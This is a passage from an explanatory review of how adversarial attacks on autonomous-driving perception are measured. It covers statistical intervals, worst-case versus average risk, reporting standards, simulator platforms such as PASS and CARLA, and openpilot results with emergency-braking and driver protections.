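Rates above zero need intervals too. Zhang and colleagues mention 22 runs for their 22 cases, so they appear to have run each case once. The car braked late in 4 of 10 cases (exact two-sided 95% interval 12% to 74%) and braked needlessly in 9 of 12 (43% to 95%). The attack can cause both, but the data do not establish which is more likely.

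Such an interval covers only chance variation under the tested conditions. A hundred runs on one road can measure the rate on that road precisely but provide little evidence about other roads. If runs on the same road tend to end the same way, ten runs on each of ten roads also provide less information than one run on each of a hundred roads.

### Average risk and the attacker's choice

An average over scenarios measures the risk in ordinary driving. If scenario s makes up a share w_s of driving and the attack succeeds there with probability p_s, the average risk is Σ w_s · p_s. If the attacker can choose the scenario, the relevant measure is the largest p_s. In the 2022 simulations, ShapeShifter caused violations only at 10 mph. With one version of the driving stack, its violation rate averaged 20% over the five speeds, but the worst case was 100%.

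The relevance of the worst case depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker with a printed poster can choose a junction where traffic is slow, but can't choose the weather when a particular car arrives. A useful worst case therefore takes the maximum over the conditions the attacker can choose, such as the location, and the average over the rest.

The highest success rate measured across scenarios is also likely to be too high when each scenario has only a few runs. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 20% in each of 20 scenarios, and researchers run each scenario ten times. There is a 49% chance that at least one scenario will show a success rate of 50% or more. To estimate the worst case fairly, researchers can use the first runs to pick the scenario, then measure its rate in a new set of runs.

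### What to report at both levels

Shen and colleagues argue that system-level results are comparable only if researchers use the same scenarios and calculate the metrics in the same way. A report of an attack should therefore describe its scenarios and metric calculations in enough detail for another team to repeat them.

At the component level, it should include:

- the attacked model's version, its confidence threshold and the rule for a successful frame
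- the success rate for each stretch of the approach, alongside the same measurement for an unaltered object
- the lengths and positions of runs of consecutive errors
- the number of filmed approaches, because frames from one approach are not independent.

At the system level, it should include:

- the software versions, tracker parameters, sensors, frame rate and braking limits
- the scenarios and speeds, how the researchers chose them, and any they excluded
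- the number of attacked and benign runs in each scenario, with counts and intervals for collisions, violations, needless stops and unfinished trips
- impact speeds, minimum times to collision and delays, with the thresholds used to count near-misses
- the average over all scenarios, and a worst case confirmed in new runs.

Researchers can avoid many disputes over thresholds by publishing one row of data per run. Another team could then rescore the runs without repeating the experiment, for example by counting near-misses at 1 second instead of 1.5, leaving out slowdowns that did not end in a complete stop, or recalculating an old driving score with new penalties.

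## Simulators, test tracks and production cars: how far the results can be trusted

Most of the collision and violation rates discussed so far come from simulated cars. A 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues lists eight papers that tested attacks on whole cars in simulation and three that used a real vehicle. A simulator is cheap, endangers nobody and can repeat the same scenario hundreds of times. But its results apply to real traffic only if the simulated images, software and brakes are close enough to the real ones.

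### How an attack runs on a simulated car

Shen and colleagues built a test platform called PASS, which shows the usual arrangement. A test runs as follows:

1. A scenario file sets the road, the car's starting position and sensors, and the other road users.
2. The simulator produces camera images and other sensor readings for the car's current position.
3. A program called the bridge passes these readings to the driving stack.
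4. The stack returns steering, throttle and brake commands through the bridge, and the simulator moves the car accordingly.
5. A metric library collects data from all the modules and calculates scores, such as the collision rate.

An experimenter can introduce an attack by placing an altered sign in the simulated scene, changing the sensor data as it crosses the bridge to the driving stack, or replacing a component inside the stack. An altered sign has to fool the detector under simulated light, so the result depends on how realistic the graphics are. If the experimenter changes the detector's output directly, the graphics no longer matter, but the experimenter has to assume that the attack would have produced that output.

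PASS also includes two real vehicles, a converted Lincoln sedan and a full-sized chassis with the same kinds of sensors. Shen and colleagues planned to use them mainly to make the simulation more realistic and to run complete tests on them only where the scene was safe and easy to set up.

### What became of PASS and SVL

PASS was meant to become a shared benchmark, because its developers argued that research groups kept building the same test equipment separately. Hu and colleagues report that by 2022 the platform had 45 STOP-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios. More than 100 teams had used early versions in two competitions. Two of the five winning teams in the 2021 competition asked for an online version because PASS needed so much computing power.

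PASS, which Hu and colleagues presented at a workshop in April 2022, is built on the simulator SVL (earlier called LGSVL). SVL's owner, LG, had already suspended its development on 1 January 2022 and announced that it would release no further versions or bug fixes that year. LG also left the Autoware Foundation, according to the foundation's published minutes (Autoware Foundation, 2022).

The developers had promised to release all the code, but the project page of Shen and colleagues lists it only as "available soon". In December 2025 the Autoware Foundation's *CES Community Demo #2* (2025) described PASS as a framework for testing how attacks affect whole systems. Researchers kept using SVL after support ended, and Ma and colleagues ran Apollo in it for their ControlLoc experiments, published in 2025. Anyone who wants to repeat such a test now has to maintain the old simulator or rebuild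 the scenes in another one, which changes the images the detector receives.

### Platforms since 2025

Most of the recent simulated tests in earlier sections used CARLA, an open-source simulator. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform built on CARLA that adds physical hardware in stages. The first stage is entirely software. In the second, a person sits in a simulated cockpit and can interrupt the driving system. In the third, the simulator's commands control a physical vehicle. The platform supports Apollo, openpilot, two small laboratory vehicles and five commercial cars, and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks.

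MetAdv also records drivers' brain activity, eye movements and takeovers. Liu and colleagues propose comparing takeover rates to measure a system's robustness. This would show how people respond to an attack, which most simulations leave out. However, a takeover ends the experiment before it is clear whether the car would have crashed, and a nervous driver may take over when the car is driving safely. The same drivers therefore also need to be tested in runs without an attack, as a baseline. The paper is a three-page demonstration and reports no test results.

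*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) links CARLA to simulators of traffic and of radio messages between cars. One configuration file starts all three, and an experimenter can combine false lidar points with false position messages. The framework can connect to a driving stack, but its developers demonstrated it by scoring a detector, a component-level evaluation.

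A model trained on real photographs may fail in a simulator just because the scene looks artificial. To address this, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, used an image generator to turn the simulated positions of vehicles and lane lines into realistic camera views, and had the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD drive using those views. They tested dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles, not attacks on perception.

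The generator would need changes before it could test a printed patch, because its inputs are boxes and lane lines and don't include the exact pattern on an object's surface. The loop also updates only twice a second. A car at 30 mph travels 6.7 m between updates, so the platform could not reproduce the short runs of missed detections that determine whether a tracker keeps a sign.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used MetaDrive, a lighter simulator that openpilot's developer also uses, because CARLA needed a Python environment that was incompatible with the paper's version of openpilot. When software compatibility determines the choice of simulator, it is harder to compare driving stacks under identical conditions.

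### Complete stacks and assembled pipelines

PASS supports complete versions of Apollo and Autoware, but its STOP-sign study used neither. The team assembled a pipeline from a detector, a tracker, a planner and a controller. The table shows what drove the car in several of the experiments described so far:

| Study | What drove the car | How the attack entered |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2022 | Assembled pipeline, three versions | Altered signs in the scene; random misses for SIB |
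| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Assembled pipeline with Apollo's lane-following planner | Random misses at filmed rates |
| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | Apollo | Positions of hijacked tracks |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | openpilot 0.9.7 | Changed outputs of the driving model |
| Sahu and colleagues, 2026 | Two end-to-end models | Changed camera images |
| Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026 | Assembled pipeline | False data from another car |

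None of these experiments ran the complete Autoware stack. In the two that ran Apollo and openpilot, the experimenters altered the perception output, so the attack did not have to fool the stack's own detector during the drive. Such a test can show how Apollo or openpilot responds to a wrong position, but a separate experiment has to measure how likely an attack is to produce that position.

An assembled pipeline lets researchers change one part at a time. In the PASS study, ShapeShifter's result at 10 mph depended on how the pipeline used a map and located the sign, although the detector and the attack stayed the same. A paper that tested only one version could have reported an effect of either 100% or 0% on "the system".

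### What a correlation of 0.75 establishes

Shen and colleagues tested whether PASS was realistic enough by comparing STOP-sign detections in the simulator with detections on a real road. They used the ShapeShifter attack and 20 real drives, and built a simulated road with a similar layout. The correlation between the two sets averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. They concluded that the simulator was realistic enough for their purpose, at least for this kind of attack.

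A correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose a detector finds a sign in 80%, 60% and 40% of real frames on three stretches of road, and in 40%, 30% and 20% of the simulated frames. The correlation is 1. But if detections are independent from frame to frame, the chance of detecting the sign in all of four frames on the first stretch is 41% on the real road (0.8⁴) and under 3% in the simulator (0.4⁴). A tracker with H = 4 would therefore confirm the real sign much more often than the simulated one.

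Distance alone can also produce a correlation, because detectors miss distant signs in both settings. The two sets of detections will therefore partly agree even if the simulator reproduces the attack badly. To separate the effect of distance from that of the attack, researchers would need to compare the difference in detection between an altered and an unaltered sign at each distance.

The comparison also covered only the detector's output. The car's behaviour depends on the brakes and on software delays too, and these can be simulated wrongly even if every detection is right. If a simulated car brakes at 6.0 m/s² and the real one manages only 5.0, the distance needed to stop from 35 mph rises from 20.4 m to 24.5 m. That difference of about four metres is almost the whole length of the stretch that best predicted whether the car would overrun the line in the 2023 STOP-sign study.

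Two of the tracker attacks described earlier, ControlLoc and the pedestrian manoeuvres, succeeded less often with a real vehicle than on recorded or simulated scenes. The simulated pedestrian tests used perfect bounding boxes, so the difference in that case may partly reflect the change of detector. For both attacks, the real-vehicle success rates measure effects on tracks, not crashes.

To check the outcome directly, researchers could run the same stack on a test track and in a simulated copy of the track, with and without the attack, and compare how much the attack raises the violation rate in each setting. STOP signs suit this test because a car can safely overrun a painted line on an empty track. Counting violations alone would take many runs. If the car overruns the line in 60% of 20 attacked runs in both settings, the 95% interval for the difference between the settings is still about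 30 percentage points either way. Comparing where the car stops and when it starts to brake would reveal a mismatch in fewer runs.

Production cars have real detectors and brakes, but researchers usually cannot inspect their internal workings or choose the software version. The tests of four production cars recorded only what appeared on the display, so they provide no braking results to check a simulator against.

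### Openpilot on recorded video

Openpilot is a useful intermediate case because people use it on real roads and researchers can read its code. Its driving model, Supercombo, estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, among other things. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the part of recorded videos that showed that vehicle and measured how far the estimate moved. The table gives the average error in metres for four attacks. The last row adds a defence that randomly resizes, pads or adds noise to the images:

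| Change to the images | Vehicle 0–20 m ahead | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| FGSM (one calculated step) | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| CAP-Attack (updated frame by frame) | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Auto-PGD (many calculated steps) | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Auto-PGD with random changes as a defence | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |

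Under Auto-PGD, a vehicle 15 m ahead would appear about 49 m away. The errors were largest at close range, where the altered area fills more of the image and the car has the least room to brake.

The defence reduced the close-range error from 34 m to 5 m, but made distant vehicles appear more than 20 m too close. The same error occurred when the images contained only random noise, so the defence itself seems to cause it. A car using the defence might brake needlessly for distant traffic, but the test used fixed recordings and could not show whether this happens. Errors can also cancel out in the table's averages, since an estimate that is 10 m too long in one frame and 10 m too short in the next has an average error of zero.

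The same study tested STOP-sign detection with YOLOv8. Auto-PGD, the strongest attack on distance estimates, left the detector's average precision at 95%, while random noise lowered it to 70%. Even the ranking of the attacks by strength therefore changed with the model and the task.

### Emergency braking and an alert driver

A car with openpilot has a driver and often a separate emergency brake, but the STOP-sign simulations included neither. Chen and colleagues added both to a closed-loop test. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six scenarios, including one in which the vehicle ahead braked to a stop and one in which another vehicle cut in. They ran each type of attack ten times from each of two starting distances in every scenario, for a total of 120 runs per type.

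The attacks changed openpilot's estimates directly. The distance attack added 10 m to the estimated gap when the vehicle ahead was within 80 m, 15 m when it was within 25 m, and 38 m when it was within 20 m. The steering attack changed the curve the car was trying to follow by 3%. An accident meant a collision or leaving the lane.

The simulated emergency brake applied 90% of its braking force when the time to collision fell below v/3.8, where v is the car's speed in metres per second, and full force below v/9.8. A forward collision warning signalled the driver to brake. The simulated driver also reacted to unusual acceleration, a short gap or a nearby lane line, always after 2.5 seconds. A copy of openpilot's firmware check blocked commands outside set limits for acceleration and braking.

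The table shows the share of attacked runs that ended in an accident:

| Protection | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driver | 60.0% | 51.7% | 30.8% |
| Emergency brake using the attacked estimates | 80.8% | 60.0% | 74.2% |
| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 0% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Driver and firmware check | 55.0% | 54.2% | 61.7% |
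| Driver, firmware check and brake with its own sensor | 0% | 46.7% | 48.3% |

The emergency brake prevented every accident under the distance attack when it had its own sensor, but fewer than one in five when it shared openpilot's false estimates. If the attack adds 38 m to the estimated distance, a vehicle 15 m ahead appears to be 53 m ahead. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the brake then calculates a time to collision of 10.6 seconds instead of 3. Both arrangements exist in real cars, according to Chen and colleagues, and some cars switch off their emergency brake when driver assistance is active. An attack on the same openpilot version could therefore be harmless in one car and dangerous in another.

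The zero is probably partly due to how early the simulated brake acts. At 50 mph, it starts to brake hard when the time to collision falls below 5.9 seconds. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 30 mph, the gap at that point is about 53 m, and braking at 6.0 m/s² to match its speed uses less than 7 m of it. A brake that acted only when a crash was imminent would have much less margin.

Emergency braking also prevented about 40% of the accidents caused by the steering attack, because it sometimes stopped the car before it left the lane. The driver's reaction time mattered more for this attack than for the distance attack. When Chen and colleagues tested the driver alone, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of steering accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. For the distance attack, the range was 40% to 55%.

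When both attacks ran together, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, firmware check and emergency brake together prevented only about half. This drop is hard to explain. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the emergency brake, which overrides the driver. But the drop was larger without the brake, when the driver and firmware check prevented only 38% of accidents.

The team also tried a learned controller that took over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. It cut collisions under the distance attack from 82.5% to 1.7% of runs but raised lane departures from 17.5% to 65.8%, so a test that counted only collisions would have greatly overstated the controller's safety.

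Without an attack, the car running openpilot crashed or left its lane in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them in the scenario where the vehicle ahead braked to a stop. The distance attack raised this accident rate from 10% to 100%. With an independent emergency brake, the attacked car had fewer accidents than the car had without the brake or an attack. To isolate the attack's effect on a protected car, researchers would need attack-free runs with the same protection.

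The 100% figure also depends on an attack that always works and is stronger than average. On recorded video, Chen and colleagues found that even Auto-PGD added less than 9 m to the estimated distance at ranges beyond 20 m, and about 34 m at shorter ranges. The driving test added 10 to 38 m. The driver is also idealized, since a real one might look away for longer than 2.5 seconds or react sooner. The percentages are more useful for comparing protections under the same fault than for estimating how often a patched vehicle would cause a crash on a real road.

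### Do results carry over to other stacks?

These differences support the common objection to system-level evaluation that a collision rate describes one combination of software, sensors and brakes. A result for Apollo may not apply to a Tesla, or even to the next version of Apollo. Chen and colleagues found that openpilot 0.9.7 keeps a larger distance from the vehicle ahead than an earlier version did. In the tests of production cars, both fully successful attacks worked on the same car and no others.

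Component scores also vary with the detector and the task. The three printed STOP-sign attacks lost more than half of their success on some unfamiliar detectors, and Auto-PGD was the strongest attack on one perception task but had almost no effect on another. A per-frame rate seems more general mainly because it leaves out the parts of the car that would make results differ between tests.

Shen and colleagues propose that researchers use the same scenarios and metrics, so that any difference in results comes from the stack. Even a single study can show how far a result holds by varying the configuration. In the 2023 STOP-sign study, changing the tracker and the braking setting barely affected the improved attack on YOLO v5, while the original attack's success depended heavily on the braking setting. However, the study ran both attacks against the same detector, so the comparison doesn't show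 whether the results would transfer to a stack with a different detector.

The reasons for a result may carry over better than the percentage does. A team that knows a stack's braking distance, frame rate and tracker parameters can predict where on the approach a run of missed detections would matter, and then test the prediction. If the prediction fails, the stack contains something missing from the explanation, such as a map or a second sensor.

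An attack that works on every stack tested may still fail on many others. Suppose an attack causes violations in all five stacks a team tests. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of stacks that would resist the attack would be 45%, by the same calculation as for runs without a crash. Open-source stacks are not a random sample of the cars on the road, and some share components, so five stacks with different detectors, sensors and planners would be better evidence than five variants of Apollo.
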